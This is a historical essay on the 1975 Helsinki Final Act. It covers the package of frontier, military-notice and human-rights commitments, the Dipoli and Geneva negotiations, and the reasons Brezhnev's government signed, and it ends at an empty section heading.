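# The Helsinki Final Act's package of security and human-rights commitments, and whether it could be repeated for AI

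## What the Final Act says and how its parts are tied together

Thirty-five states signed the Helsinki Final Act, an agreement on security, economic co-operation and human contacts in Europe, on 1 August 1975. It concluded the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), in which the Soviet Union and its allies negotiated for two years with the United States, Canada and almost every country of Western Europe. In one document, the signatories promised to respect each other's frontiers, to announce large military exercises beforehand, to respect human rights, and to let families, travellers and newspapers move more easily between East and West. The Act is not a treaty, and no court can enforce it.

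That line had divided Europe for thirty years. It separated the communist states of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, from the members of NATO, the American-led alliance. Some neutral countries belonged to neither. Germany had become two states, one in each bloc, and the victors of the Second World War had never concluded a peace treaty to settle Germany's borders.

Moscow first proposed a European security conference in February 1954 but met with little interest. The idea revived with détente, the easing of tension between the blocs that began in the late 1960s. NATO wanted practical improvements in Berlin before it would agree to a conference, and a four-power accord of September 1971 provided them, according to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE)* (1975), a summary by US officials dated 23 July 1975. Preparatory talks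 opened in Helsinki in November 1972, foreign ministers met there in July 1973, and diplomats then worked on the text in Geneva until July 1975.

Only two European countries, Albania and Andorra, stayed away, as Bond notes in *The Helsinki Final Act at 50* (2025). The participating states worked under the rules of procedure in the CSCE's *Final Recommendation of the Helsinki Consultations* (1973). Each state took part as an equal and "outside military alliances", and the conference decided by consensus, which meant that no representative had raised an objection and presented it as an obstacle to the decision. San Marino, which paid 0.2 per cent of the conference's costs, had the same formal power to block a clause as the Soviet Union, which paid 8.8 per cent. Moscow could therefore have blocked any sentence of the Final Act, including those on human rights, but did not.

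The English text of the CSCE's *Final Act* (1975) fills some sixty printed pages, divided into groups of subjects that the negotiators called baskets. Basket I deals with security, Basket II with economics, science, technology and the environment, and Basket III with human contacts, information, culture and education. The Act also has a short chapter on follow-up, which some participants counted as a fourth basket, and a few pages on the Mediterranean, included at Malta's insistence.

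### The ten principles

Basket I opens with ten principles for relations between the signatories, whatever their political or social systems.

| Principle | Core of the promise |
|---|---|
| I. Sovereign equality | Each state chooses its own political system, laws and alliances |
| II. No threat or use of force | No force against another state's territory or independence |
| III. Inviolability of frontiers | No assault on any frontier in Europe and no seizure of territory |
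| IV. Territorial integrity | No military occupation, and no recognition of one as legal |
| V. Peaceful settlement of disputes | Negotiation, mediation, arbitration or courts |
| VI. Non-intervention in internal affairs | No intervention in matters within another state's domestic jurisdiction |
| VII. Respect for human rights | Freedom of thought, conscience, religion or belief among them |
| VIII. Self-determination of peoples | Peoples decide their political status without outside interference |
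| IX. Co-operation among states | Co-operation in all fields, with a role for organizations and persons |
| X. Good faith | States keep their legal obligations and implement the Final Act |

The Soviet delegation regarded this declaration as the heart of the conference, and Principle III as the heart of the declaration. In it the states call all frontiers in Europe "inviolable" and promise neither to assault them nor to demand any part of a participant's territory. Frontiers can still change "by peaceful means and by agreement", under a sentence in Principle I on which West Germany insisted. The signatories thus ruled out force and unilateral seizure but left open a later merger of two willing German states. In *Codification of the inviolability of frontiers principle in the Helsinki Final Act*, Sadigbayli (2022) warns against pitting the principles against each other. He argues that the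 territorial clauses share one purpose, the stability of frontiers, and that the apparent contradictions fade if one reads them with that purpose in mind.

Under Principle VI the states renounce "any intervention, direct or indirect, individual or collective" in another state's domestic affairs. The main kinds it lists are armed intervention or the threat of it; military, political, economic or other coercion meant to bend another state's sovereign choices to one's own interest; and help for terrorists or for anyone trying to overthrow another state's regime by violence. The ban applies "regardless of their mutual relations", so it also covers allies. Western governments had aimed their own proposals on non-intervention mainly at Soviet conduct such as the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia, according to Meeter (1977), in *The Relation of the Helsinki Final Act to the Emigration of Soviet Jews*.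 The principle was therefore partly a Western demand, although Moscow later invoked it against Western criticism.

In Principle VII, the states promise to respect human rights and fundamental freedoms for everyone, without distinction of race, sex, language or religion. These include the freedom to practise a religion alone or with others, and equality before the law for members of national minorities. The states take as their standard the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, together with the UN covenants on human rights where these bind them. They also recognize respect for such rights as "an essential factor" for peace and friendly relations, which makes a government's treatment of its own citizens part of its dealings with other governments. Most of the declaration concerns what states owe one another, but here the signatories also accept that each person is entitled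 "to know and act upon" his or her rights and duties in the field of human rights. They thereby acknowledge that a private person may read the promises and act on them.

### Military notice and trade

The rest of Basket I consists mostly of confidence-building measures, which make one side's military activity more predictable to the other. A state that plans an exercise of more than 25,000 troops is to notify all other participants at least 21 days ahead, or as early as it can if the exercise is arranged later than that. The notice covers the purpose of the exercise, the states involved, the type and strength of the forces, the area and the expected duration. Troops massing near a border for an exercise look much like troops massing for an attack, and advance notice makes the two easier to tell apart.

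The measures are modest, and the whole scheme "rests upon a voluntary basis". A state with territory outside Europe, such as the Soviet Union, need announce an exercise only if it takes place within 250 kilometres of a frontier that it shares with another European participant or that faces one. Observers attend by invitation, and the host decides how many come and what conditions they work under. States can choose whether to give notice of smaller exercises and other troop movements.

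Basket II is long and caused less controversy. In it, the states agree to promote trade, improve working conditions for foreign business representatives, publish more economic statistics, and co-operate in industry, science and pollution control. The United States pursued no major economic aims at the conference and preferred to handle economic matters in trade negotiations elsewhere.

### Basket III

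The Final Act sets out human rights in Principle VII, although Basket III is often described as its human-rights part. Basket III deals with practical cases, many of them involving people separated from relatives by the division of Europe, and its promises are specific enough for an outsider to check.

Governments will "favourably consider" applications to enter or leave for family visits, give priority to cases of serious illness or death, and keep the fees acceptable. When relatives want to live together again, governments are to handle the request in a "positive and humanitarian spirit", reconsider a refusal at reasonably short intervals, and charge for a renewed application only if they grant it. Applying must not change the rights of the applicant or the family, which is important in countries where asking to leave could bring reprisals. Governments will also look favourably on exit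 and entry permits for citizens of different states who want to marry, and the couple may then apply to settle with their children in either country. The states intend to simplify their procedures for other travel "gradually".

On information, the signatories agree to encourage imports of foreign newspapers, more places that sell them, and better access to them in large libraries. They "express the hope" that the spread of radio broadcasting will continue, but do not promise to stop jamming foreign stations. The commitments to journalists are firmer. Permanently accredited journalists are to receive multiple-entry visas. Governments will give correspondents more chances to travel and to speak with their sources, let them bring in their equipment, and allow them to send their reports home in full. A government that expels an accredited journalist must give the reasons.

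Basket III is plainly hedged: states will take measures "which they consider appropriate", and the states concerned will settle questions of human contact "under mutually acceptable conditions". But the military measures are full of similar language, so loose wording alone does not show which promises a government meant to keep. The larger imbalance was that Basket III required more change from the Soviet Union and its allies than from the West, as the US Helsinki Commission, an official body that follows compliance with the Final Act, pointed out in *Implementation of the Final Act Findings and Recommendations Two Years After Helsinki*. An open society already permits most of what Basket III covers, though the commission added that France, Britain and the United States had not yet fully adjusted their own visa practices.

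### What ties the parts together

The usual explanation for why a government would accept obligations that fall mostly on itself is that it gets something else in return. Issue linkage means making agreement on one subject depend on agreement on another. A package is a set of commitments linked in this way, which each party accepts or refuses as a whole. Suppose one government badly wants its frontiers respected and would rather not ease travel, while another has the opposite priorities. If they negotiate the subjects separately, one of them loses on each subject and refuses to agree, but if they negotiate both together, each may gain more than it gives up. Linkage was easy at Helsinki because decisions required consensus, so any state could withhold its assent from the part that others wanted.

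This leverage shrinks once every state has signed. A state that has obtained its frontier clause may then be tempted to ignore its other commitments, but four features of the Final Act make it harder to do so unnoticed.

A single set of signatures covers all the commitments in the Final Act, so Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, could not sign Principle III without also signing Principle VII. The 1973 rules allowed a state that attended as an observer to later accept only some of the decisions, but all thirty-five states signed the whole document.

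The declaration ends by committing the states to apply all ten principles "equally and unreservedly", with "each of them being interpreted taking into account the others". No government can therefore argue from the text that frontiers rank above human rights. This clause covers only the ten principles, but an opening statement links Baskets II and III to them by providing that co-operation should respect the principles in full. States can use that link to support human rights or to object to outside interference, since non-intervention is also one of the ten.

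Each government also undertook to publish the Final Act at home and to "disseminate it and make it known as widely as possible". This was an odd commitment for a state that censored its press. It had to give its own citizens a list of what it had promised about them, and Soviet dissidents soon used that list.

Finally, the signatories agreed that their representatives would meet in Belgrade in 1977, after a preparatory meeting on 15 June, for "a thorough exchange of views" on how the commitments had been carried out. Every government therefore knew that it would face questions within about two years. The Final Act guaranteed only this one review meeting and left it to the delegates there to arrange any others.

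None of these features carries a penalty, and the Final Act does not free a state from its promise on frontiers if another state imprisons its own critics. After the signing, governments and citizens had to argue that the parts were linked.

### Politically binding, and open to two readings

Participating states call their commitments politically binding, meaning that governments have promised them to one another but nobody can enforce them in law. The signatories made this clear by declaring the Final Act "not eligible for registration" under Article 102 of the UN Charter, which covers the registration of treaties. Western delegations had said openly that they were not assuming legal duties, but the Soviet Union, Switzerland and Romania objected to stating explicitly in the text that it was not a treaty.

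Fastenrath, in *The Legal Significance of CSCE/OSCE Documents*, traces agreements that are not legally binding back to gentlemen's agreements between statesmen, which rested on trust in one's partner. The international lawyer Oscar Schachter (1977), in *The Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements*, accepted that breaching such an agreement gives no ground for reparations or a lawsuit, but denied that the parties may act as if they had agreed to nothing. In his view, the commitment works inside a state as an instruction to officials, who should change national practice where it falls short. Between states, it entitles every party to raise another's conduct, even on matters that used to be purely domestic, because each government has accepted by making the pact that those matters are no longer its concern alone. Schachter added that if parties disregard an agreement on a large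 enough scale, they may in effect end it.

Moscow did not accept that conclusion for its own citizens. It held that emigration and the treatment of dissidents fell within domestic jurisdiction, so foreign complaints about them breached Principle VI. In February 1976 the newspaper *Izvestia* even accused Belgium of violating the Final Act by letting an international conference on Soviet Jews meet there. Western governments relied on Principle VII and the promises on human contacts, and held that asking about a commitment is not intervention. Meeter concluded that the text contains language to justify either position.

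The Western reading seems stronger when applied to criticism. Principle VI names force, coercion and support for violent subversion as kinds of intervention, and a diplomatic protest or a conference in Brussels is none of these. If every question about human rights counted as intervention, Principle VII would also lose most of its meaning between states, which is hard to reconcile with the equal-weight clause. The Soviet objection has more support in the wording when it concerns economic pressure, because a government that withholds trade until another changes its emigration rules comes much closer to the "political, economic or other coercion" that the signatories renounced.

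No court or committee had the power to choose between the readings, and neither side could impose its own because decisions required consensus. The participating states did not jointly declare that human-rights commitments are of "direct and legitimate concern" to all of them until October 1991, at a CSCE meeting in Moscow two months before the Soviet Union dissolved.

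## How human rights entered a Soviet security conference, 1969–1975

On 17 March 1969, the Warsaw Pact governments met in Budapest and revived the idea of a European conference in an open message to every country in Europe. The message, soon known as the Budapest Appeal, did not mention human rights. The French text, *Message adressé par les États membres du Pacte de Varsovie* (1969), calls the inviolability of existing frontiers an essential condition of security. It singles out Poland's western border on the Oder and Neisse rivers and the border between the two German states. It also demands that West Germany stop claiming to represent all Germans, give up any access to nuclear weapons, and accept that West Berlin does not belong to it. It proposes co-operation on energy, transport, public health and similar matters.

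The Appeal came seven months after Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and Western diplomats read it with that in mind. Bürgisser and Zala's *Geneva, Helsinki, and the Making of the CSCE* (2026) contains 104 diplomatic documents from fifteen countries, NATO and the European Union. In a memorandum of 22 March 1969, French officials thought Moscow wanted the West to forget Czechoslovakia and wanted to resume its dialogue with Washington while it quarrelled with China. The Polish foreign minister saw the conference as "a convenient tool" for getting Poland's borders recognized, but worried that it would drift into harmless subjects such as tourism and culture. Poland is the only former Warsaw Pact member among the contributors, so the collection shows Soviet thinking mostly as other governments reported it.

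An early reply from Federico Sensi, the Italian ambassador in Moscow, foreshadowed the West's later approach. On 27 March he advised his minister not to let the Soviet side set the agenda. Before discussing co-operation, he wrote, Western governments should return to the UN Charter, non-interference and the defence of fundamental freedoms.

### The price of admission

Western governments first set conditions for attending. The original Soviet proposal of 1954 had left out the United States and Canada. When Finland offered in May 1969 to host a conference, most Western and neutral governments replied that American participation was indispensable. The Canadian government argued that Europe's wars had repeatedly drawn Canada in, and it tied its participation to that of the United States to avoid "second class status". The Warsaw Pact agreed to include both countries.

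The West German government would not begin even preparatory talks until it was sure that the four-power accord on Berlin of September 1971 would take effect, which meant waiting until the powers signed its final protocol on 3 June 1972. NATO also wanted negotiations on reducing troops in central Europe, known as Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions, but Moscow wanted to keep that subject out of the conference. In September 1972 the Nixon administration offered to accept the conference if the Soviet Union agreed to exploratory talks on troops, and the two negotiations then ran side by side. The troop talks opened in Vienna on 30 October 1973, without the neutral countries.

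While these conditions were being met, Moscow obtained through other agreements much of what it had wanted from a conference. West Germany accepted the Oder–Neisse border in its 1970 treaties with the Soviet Union and Poland, and the Berlin settlement opened the way to Western recognition of East Germany. At a 2002 seminar of retired diplomats, Sir Brian Fall, deputy head of the British delegation to the preparatory talks, recalled that the Russians as a result "found themselves rather stuck on their conference bandwagon" (transcript in Kandiah and Staerck 2006, *The Helsinki Negotiations*). They still wanted all of Europe to confirm the borders together, and they had campaigned for the conference too publicly to drop it. Most Western governments could have done without a conference, so they could ask for a lot in return.

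### What to ask for

By May 1972 the West German government wanted better contacts between people and a freer exchange of information, which it called the most important visible benchmark of détente. It had divided German families in mind. That August Canadian officials drew up a list of subjects that included family reunification, marriages between citizens of different states, publications and broadcasting. They preferred "low-key persuasion" to attacking communist regimes directly. In Warsaw, a deputy foreign minister had already warned in June that the West would use such subjects for "ideological infiltration".

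British officials were more suspicious of the idea. Their government had expelled 105 Soviet officials for spying in September 1971, and they expected Moscow to use a conference to tighten its hold on Eastern Europe and weaken NATO. As the prospect of a conference became real, they decided to try to use it to put Moscow on the defensive, according to the Foreign Office Historians' *Preparing for Helsinki* (2020). If Brezhnev wanted to talk about pan-European co-operation, they would ask what it meant for people who wanted to visit a sister or buy a newspaper.

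The British participants later disagreed about whether this amounted to a human-rights policy. Roger Beetham, then at the embassy in Helsinki, credited his colleague Crispin Tickell with planning from the start to make human rights a condition for the conference. Fall thought this got the emphasis wrong. As he remembered it, the delegation wanted a human-rights principle in the declaration so that the text would be respectable in the West, and then "just left it there" and concentrated on travel, information and human contacts. Fall's version fits the Western papers of 1972 better, since they deal mainly with people and information crossing borders.

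Fall also gave a reason for preferring a text without legal force. Western lawyers would have insisted that a binding agreement include the usual exceptions for public health, safety and morals. Fall said Britain's own interior ministry would then have stripped the promises of substance before the KGB, the Soviet security service, had to. By giving up enforcement, the negotiators could ask for more specific promises.

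### Dipoli: the agenda first, the conference later

On 22 November 1972, ambassadors and their staffs met at Dipoli, the students' union building of the Helsinki University of Technology, for talks that lasted 199 days. According to Fall, the Soviet delegation wanted to spend about a week and a half settling the agenda, date and place of the conference. The Western delegations refused to commit to a conference until they could expect a detailed discussion of the subjects they cared about.

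Three things helped the Western side hold out. NATO had told its members beforehand to make concessions only in return for equivalent ones from the East. The nine members of the European Community were trying out a new procedure for agreeing on foreign policy together. And under the consensus rule, any text that the Soviet delegation blocked also delayed the conference that Moscow wanted. Anthony Elliott, the British ambassador in Helsinki, noted that the Russians could count on the regular support of only six of the thirty-four delegations, while the neutral countries had every reason to keep pressing their own views. He enjoyed watching Soviet diplomats defend their domestic policies against criticism from Liechtenstein in front of their allies.

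The baskets began as a way to sort proposals. In January 1973 the Swiss delegation compiled and classified the submitted proposals in a single document. The participants then grouped them under numbered headings and wrote a mandate, or terms of reference, for each planned subcommittee. The mandates mattered because they committed the delegations to specific topics. If the ambassadors had agreed only on a broad declaration about peaceful relations, the Soviet side could have set family visits aside. Once a mandate included family visits, thirty-five delegations had to draft a text about them in Geneva.

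The Western delegations disagreed over wording. Canada wanted the heading "freer movement" and complained in January that most of its Community allies were ready to settle for the softer "human contacts". "Human contacts" became the heading, but the mandates also covered freer movement, family reunification and mixed marriages. Non-interference was harder to settle. The Soviet delegation wanted every measure in Basket III to be subordinate to that principle, so that a government could reject an awkward request as meddling. It dropped the demand on 17 May 1973, apparently to avoid more delay, and the talks ended on 8 June.

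The Foreign Office Historians conclude that the Soviet side never fully regained the initiative after Dipoli. That is a fair judgement about the list of subjects, but nobody had yet promised anything about them, and Soviet negotiators brought non-interference back in Geneva in different wording.

Foreign ministers approved the mandates in Helsinki in early July. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told his Canadian colleague Mitchell Sharp that "wars were not caused by problems of marriages, visas, travel or tourism". Sharp answered that lasting peace required people to stop mistrusting one another, and that they would do so by meeting. After the ministers left, Elliott reported to London that the Soviets' wish for a closing summit would give the West the same leverage in the next stage as their wish for a conference had given it in this one.

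### Drafting in Geneva

The main negotiation opened in Geneva on 18 September 1973. Delegations submitted proposals in subcommittees and merged them sentence by sentence, putting square brackets around disputed words. They removed the brackets only when no one objected. Since each side cared most about different texts, a delegation that wanted progress in one subcommittee could delay work in another.

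British diplomats planned to slow the committee drafting the ten principles, where the Soviet Union wanted quick results, until the committee on human contacts and information caught up. Keith Hamilton, the Foreign Office historian who wrote the opening paper in Kandiah and Staerck, calls the method "competing procrastination". It led to long stretches in which nothing happened. In December 1973 the Canadian delegation saw no sign that the Warsaw Pact would accept more than a statement of good intentions on human contacts, "well hedged" by restrictive principles. A Polish assessment from the following month shows that this was the aim. If the East had to accept Western demands on human rights, according to the assessment, governments should carry them out with full respect for sovereignty, non-interference and each state's own "laws and customs".

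### Frontiers that could still change

The Soviet delegation wanted a principle on the inviolability of frontiers that stood alone and had no exceptions. That wording might have ruled out German reunification. Willy Brandt, the West German chancellor, reminded Brezhnev in February 1974 that under their 1970 treaty states kept a sovereign right to change their frontiers peacefully, and argued that the conference could recognize the same right. The other Community members had their own reason to agree, because a rigid rule might one day obstruct a political union in Western Europe.

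At first the West Germans insisted on attaching a statement on peaceful change to the frontier principle itself. In March 1974 they suddenly gave way, and on 5 April all the participants agreed to put the statement elsewhere in the declaration. The British had objected because they regarded peaceful change as "the one real bargaining counter which the West possessed". Hamilton thinks they turned out to be right, since the Soviet side went on resisting concessions in the other baskets.

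It took almost another year to settle the exact words and where to put them. In early March 1975, the other Western governments learned that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a formula without consulting them. Italian diplomats complained that Washington had treated the matter as a purely German one and had sacrificed Europe's political future to its understanding with Moscow. Punctuation mattered too, and the historian Michael Cotey Morgan remarks in *The Final Act* on the effect that "the presence or absence of a comma" could have.

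The sentence allowing frontiers to be changed peacefully and by agreement went into Principle I, on sovereign equality. This left Principle III, on the inviolability of frontiers, without an exception that would have made it less valuable to Moscow. Each side could then emphasize to its own public the principle it preferred.

### Whose laws would govern Basket III

By May 1974 the work on Basket III had almost stopped. The heads of the European Community delegations were considering whether to warn the Soviet Union that they would adjourn the conference in July, perhaps indefinitely. The dispute was over whether promises about visits and newspapers should apply only within the limits of each country's laws and customs. The Soviet delegation would not accept a text that left out domestic law, but limiting every promise this way would let a government cancel one by pointing to its own passport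 rules.

In June, Finland proposed a compromise that the Americans and Russians had worked out privately, but the Nine found it inadequate. At the end of July, a group of neutral and non-aligned states, including Switzerland, Austria, Sweden, Finland and Yugoslavia, offered a "package deal" that both sides accepted. Bürgisser and Zala describe it as a balance in which governments would carry out Basket III subject to sovereignty and non-interference, as Moscow wished, but also in line with human rights, fundamental freedoms and their international obligations, as the West demanded.

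The signed text strikes this balance through cross-references. The drafters left "laws and customs" out of Basket III and had its preamble refer to the ten principles as a whole. In Principle I the states recognize one another's right to determine their own "laws and regulations". In Principle X they promise to conform with their obligations under international law when they use this right, and to pay due regard to the Final Act and implement it. A Soviet official could therefore still refuse an exit visa under Soviet law, but the applicant or a foreign diplomat could answer that the Soviet government had undertaken to apply its laws with those promises in mind.

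The neutral states were useful as brokers because they had interests of their own. Austria wanted easier contacts for its citizens, many of whom had relatives across the border, and its delegate said that it pursued "purely practical goals" rather than a mission. Switzerland had a scheme for settling disputes peacefully, but it failed to win agreement. The consensus rule also let a small state pursue aims that nobody else shared. Malta, for example, nearly upset the preparatory talks in their last days by demanding that the conference admit Arab states.

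### Kissinger and the Nine

The nine European Community governments pushed hardest for Basket III, with strong support from Canada. Henry Kissinger, who ran American foreign policy under Presidents Nixon and Ford, did not push for it. The US Congress was then trying to use trade to make Moscow allow more emigration, but the administration treated the conference as a side issue in its relations with the Soviet Union.

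Kissinger's advisers treated the Basket III demands as coming from the allies. Sonnenfeldt and Hartman (1974), in *Telegram From the Department of State to Secretary of State Kissinger*, suggested on 18 May that he tell the Soviet ambassador that Washington could not "deliver" its allies on Basket III. They thought the allies would settle for liberal language on family reunification, family visits and foreign publications, plus three or four items from a list of six that included working conditions for journalists, religious contacts and an end to radio jamming. All of it could be general, with no commitment to "specific and detailed courses of action". The Europeans and Canadians eventually got considerably more specific wording on families and journalists.

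The American records that include Sonnenfeldt and Hartman's telegram also include some of Kissinger's remarks. On 28 May 1974, in Damascus, he told a Syrian minister not to worry about the European conference: "If it achieves security, it will be an accident." Around midnight he met Gromyko at the Soviet embassy there and discussed the Finnish proposal. "We will help manage it", Kissinger said, adding that he was having a lot of trouble with the Europeans over the summit. In August, in a five-minute briefing for the newly sworn-in President Ford, he said that the United States "never wanted" the conference and called the large questions in its text "meaningless".

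Tickell, who headed the responsible department in London, complained that Kissinger did not understand the "genuinely idealistic element" in the European approach. Hamilton notes drily that Kissinger took the conference seriously only when he wrote his books. Still, US diplomats at Dipoli generally supported their allies' positions, and in 1975 Kissinger himself presented a Western offer on Basket III to Gromyko.

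The Nine also did not always act together. West Germany gave up its position on frontiers in March 1974, and in December, during a visit by Brezhnev, France agreed to a new draft of the Basket III preamble that its partners refused to accept. The records are more consistent about the importance of Western unity than about who was responsible for it, since foreign ministries tend to emphasise their own role. French officials wrote that the Community's joint positions were mostly French drafts, British officials thought they had led, and the Italians claimed to have noticed the first Soviet thaw.

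### A summit in exchange for concessions

The negotiations began to loosen up in October 1974, and by Christmas the delegations had a text on family reunification. Thomas Delworth, the head of the Canadian delegation, called it the "greatest single achievement to date". He attributed it to months of Western persistence and to a series of Soviet concessions around Brezhnev's meetings with Ford in Vladivostok and with the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, at Rambouillet.

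Brezhnev wanted leaders to sign the document at a summit in the spring or summer of 1975, and this deadline gave the West leverage. That spring Michael Alexander, a British negotiator, proposed a "global solution" for the unresolved parts of the chapters on human contacts and information. The West would put all its outstanding requests into one offer. If the Soviet Union accepted quickly and made substantial concessions, the West would assure it that no further demands would follow. If it refused, the talks would go on indefinitely, and later terms might be no better. The other Western delegations adopted the idea. Kissinger put the package to Gromyko, and the Soviet Union accepted it, which left a manageable number of open questions. On 26 May the Community's foreign ministers met in Dublin and discussed using the Soviet request for a July summit to obtain concessions on the rest.

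An offer of this kind works only if the other side believes the threat of delay. By 1975 it was credible, because the Western delegations had shown for more than two years that they could wait. Public interest in the conference had also faded so far that no Western leader faced much pressure to finish. Brezhnev was under more pressure, for reasons of Soviet politics.

The method achieved less on military matters. In May 1974 Sonnenfeldt and Hartman thought the allies might settle for 30 days' notice of exercises by a reinforced division or more, covering Soviet territory within about 700 kilometres of its western frontier. The Soviet delegation was then offering five days' notice of exercises by much larger formations in border zones. The states agreed on 21 days and 250 kilometres, so Moscow moved a long way on time but much less on territory.

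The Geneva talks ended on 21 July 1975. Few of the drafters were proud of the text. Roy Reeve, a young member of the British delegation, wrote a parody called the "Ultimate Act", in which the participating states wish it to be understood "that they are not committed to anything". The official British report was more confident, concluding that the Soviet leaders would extract all the propaganda they could from the summit, but that "they have paid quite a high price" for it.

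### Borders in exchange for human rights?

Morgan (2018), in *The Final Act*, a history based on research in eight countries, argues that the signatories "established the rules for revising" the status quo rather than cementing it. He rejects the usual summary, in which the West recognized Europe's borders and the Soviet Union accepted human rights in return. According to Bloed, in *Michael Cotey Morgan, The Final Act*, a review by a long-time participant in CSCE meetings, Morgan reasons that the West won a war of attrition because it was patient and Moscow was in a hurry. The West secured acceptance that borders could be changed peacefully, a separate principle on human rights and a clause tying the ten principles together, all of which the Warsaw Pact had long resisted.

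The dates support much of this. If the West had traded borders for human rights, West Germany's concession on frontiers in the spring of 1974 should have eased the negotiations on Basket III. Instead, the deadlock grew worse, and by late May the Nine were considering an adjournment. Soviet concessions on human contacts came later, as the summit Brezhnev hoped for approached. In return for the specific promises in Basket III, the West mainly agreed to end the conference with a summit, on a date that suited Moscow. Borders still mattered, because Brezhnev wanted the summit largely to have the frontiers solemnly confirmed. But West Germany had already accepted the most disputed of them in 1970, and in Helsinki the West added a political promise that still allowed borders to be changed by agreement.

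Moscow did gain something from the Final Act. Sir Terence Garvey, the British ambassador there, wrote in September 1975 that Soviet leaders would take the Western signatures as confirmation that NATO would not try to change Europe's borders, whatever the text said about peaceful change. He expected them also to make sure that anyone in Eastern Europe who had hoped for change took note. The Polish leadership judged that the Final Act matched Poland's vital interests. Each side got something it valued, as is commonly said, but the Western concession on borders was smaller and less new than that summary suggests.

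Morgan's own formula is also somewhat overstated. Francis Sempa, reviewing *The Final Act*, thinks Morgan inflates the importance of the accords, and the clause on frontiers, at least, was modest. It restated a right that Brandt said states already had, and it created no procedure for using it. Two states had to agree to change a frontier between them, and in 1975 no East German government could have agreed to a merger without Moscow's permission. That November, James Callaghan, the British foreign secretary, accepted his ambassadors' view that the conference was unlikely to change Soviet relations with Eastern Europe significantly.

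## Why the Soviet leadership signed

When Brezhnev signed the Final Act, he already had most of what Moscow had first wanted from a European conference. West Germany had signed border treaties in 1970, the two German states had normalized relations in 1972, and the United States had recognized East Germany in 1974. Yet he also accepted the human-rights commitments. In *Towards a Pan-European Security*, a study of Soviet proposals since the early 1950s, Hotta (2026) concludes that historians cannot yet fully explain why the Kremlin still insisted on a summit by then.

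Most of the inside evidence comes from Soviet officials who wrote decades later. Anatoly Adamishin ran the Foreign Ministry department that handled the conference from day to day, and he spent two months with the delegation in Geneva. He published his recollections in 2005 in an article called *The Final Act*, the same title as Morgan's history. His memory is unreliable on details, such as the document's length, which he gives as 30,000 pages, but he saw the arguments firsthand. Anatoly Kovalev, the deputy foreign minister who headed the delegation, and the diplomat Yuri Kashlev also left memoirs. Anatoly Chernyaev, deputy head of the Central Committee's International Department, which dealt with foreign communist parties, kept a diary at the time.

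### Borders without a peace treaty

In April 1966 Adamishin interpreted for Gromyko in Rome, where the foreign minister sounded out the Italian government about a conference. As Adamishin saw it, a conference was attractive because it could fix Europe's borders without anyone having to discuss a German peace treaty. *Basketball, sauna and an aviator from Germany* (Dometeit, 2025) cites a similar account in Kashlev's memoirs. Kashlev wrote that Gromyko wanted a treaty, binding in international law, in which all of Europe would confirm the new borders and the division of Germany. The conference would serve as a kind of substitute for a peace treaty with Germany.

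Moscow had sought a European security agreement in some form for twenty years. Hotta traces the idea to February 1954, when the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed a collective security treaty for all of Europe while trying to stop West Germany from rearming. West Germany still joined NATO in May 1955. Moscow asked for less in later proposals, and by 1969 it sought little beyond recognition of the status quo. West Germany's treaties then made even this aim "almost obsolete", according to Bencsik's *The German Question and the Role of Borders Before and After Helsinki* (2025).

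A conference could still add the signatures of the United States, Canada and nearly all of Western Europe. The clause allowing peaceful changes to frontiers did little to reduce the value of those signatures, since Germany could not reunite without Soviet consent. Adamishin suspects that West Germany's own allies were not keen on reunification either. Years later, he and his colleagues asked themselves more than once why they should continue with the review meetings, since they had secured the frontiers and the process now brought only problems.

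Moscow wanted more than recognition of borders. In 1969 the Soviet leadership suggested to its allies that the agenda cover only a declaration renouncing force and a general improvement in economic co-operation. The documents in Bürgisser and Zala show that the Polish foreign minister feared Moscow's hurry would lose the East the recognition of borders. Soviet negotiators also pressed for a permanent European body but did not get one. NATO warned its members that such a "political court of appeal" might let the Russians interfere in Western affairs. The East had also been the first to ask for follow-up meetings, but by late 1974 Italian diplomats noticed that the West had become more interested in them. The East had probably lost interest because Soviet officials had worked out what the meetings would discuss.

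Moscow had long wanted recognized borders, which explains why it started the process. That wish explains less well why Moscow conceded more in exchange for them in 1975, when it needed recognition less, than it had been willing to concede in 1972.

### Brezhnev's summit

Adamishin gives most of the credit to Brezhnev, who acted as the conference's patron inside the leadership. Brezhnev was a war veteran and was strongly drawn to the prospect of summing up the war's results with the leaders of Europe and North America. Conservatives held a majority in the top leadership, but according to Adamishin they kept silent because they did not want to oppose the General Secretary.

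Chernyaev's diary supports this. Svetlana Savranskaya, who edited *Anatoly S. Chernyaev Diary, 1973* (Chernyaev 2013), summarizes a debate throughout that year over the Soviet position on Basket III. Chernyaev's colleagues thought it obvious that the Soviet Union should limit the conference to security and the recognition of East Germany. Mikhail Suslov, the Politburo's chief ideologist, opposed any rapprochement with the West. The pressure to include human rights came partly from the communist parties of Western Europe. Brezhnev's commitment to détente prevailed over the objections.

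Foreign governments noticed how much Brezhnev wanted the signing. In August 1974 Soviet officials told the Austrians that they hoped to finish "within a few months". In the spring of 1975 NATO governments threatened not to sign unless Moscow stopped supporting the Portuguese Communist Party. This threat made sense only if they thought the Soviet leaders badly wanted their signatures. Western observers expected the summit to strengthen both Brezhnev's position and his country's prestige.

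Brezhnev's health may account for part of the hurry. Adamishin remembers him as "full of life and mental vigor", but that description fits 1973 better than 1975. Chernyaev wrote in his diary on 9 February 1975 that Brezhnev was ill, that people were saying he would not recover, and that foreign radio stations were discussing his successors (Russian text, *Советская политика 1972-1991 гг* (*Soviet Policy 1972–1991*)). Dometeit, who interviewed the Finnish negotiator Markku Reimaa, adds that Brezhnev's standing in the Politburo was starting to crumble. Reimaa thinks the summer of 1975 was the last chance to conclude the conference.

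The concessions the Soviets had to make to get a summit also grew gradually. In November 1972 the Soviet delegation hoped to have a declaration on borders and the renunciation of force ready by Christmas. A NATO official later joked that the Russians had originally planned nothing more for Basket III than extra exchanges "between La Scala and the Bolshoi". By the time they faced the whole text, Brezhnev had put more than two years and much of his prestige into the conference, and each further concession was small compared with the embarrassment of walking away. Delworth, the Canadian negotiator, wrote in 1975 that the Soviets had invested so much in the document that they could not afterwards "pretend that it never happened".

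Brezhnev's personal stake explains the timing well, especially why important Soviet concessions came around his meetings with Western leaders, but it cannot explain the policy, which was already ten years old when he took power.

### Trade and technology

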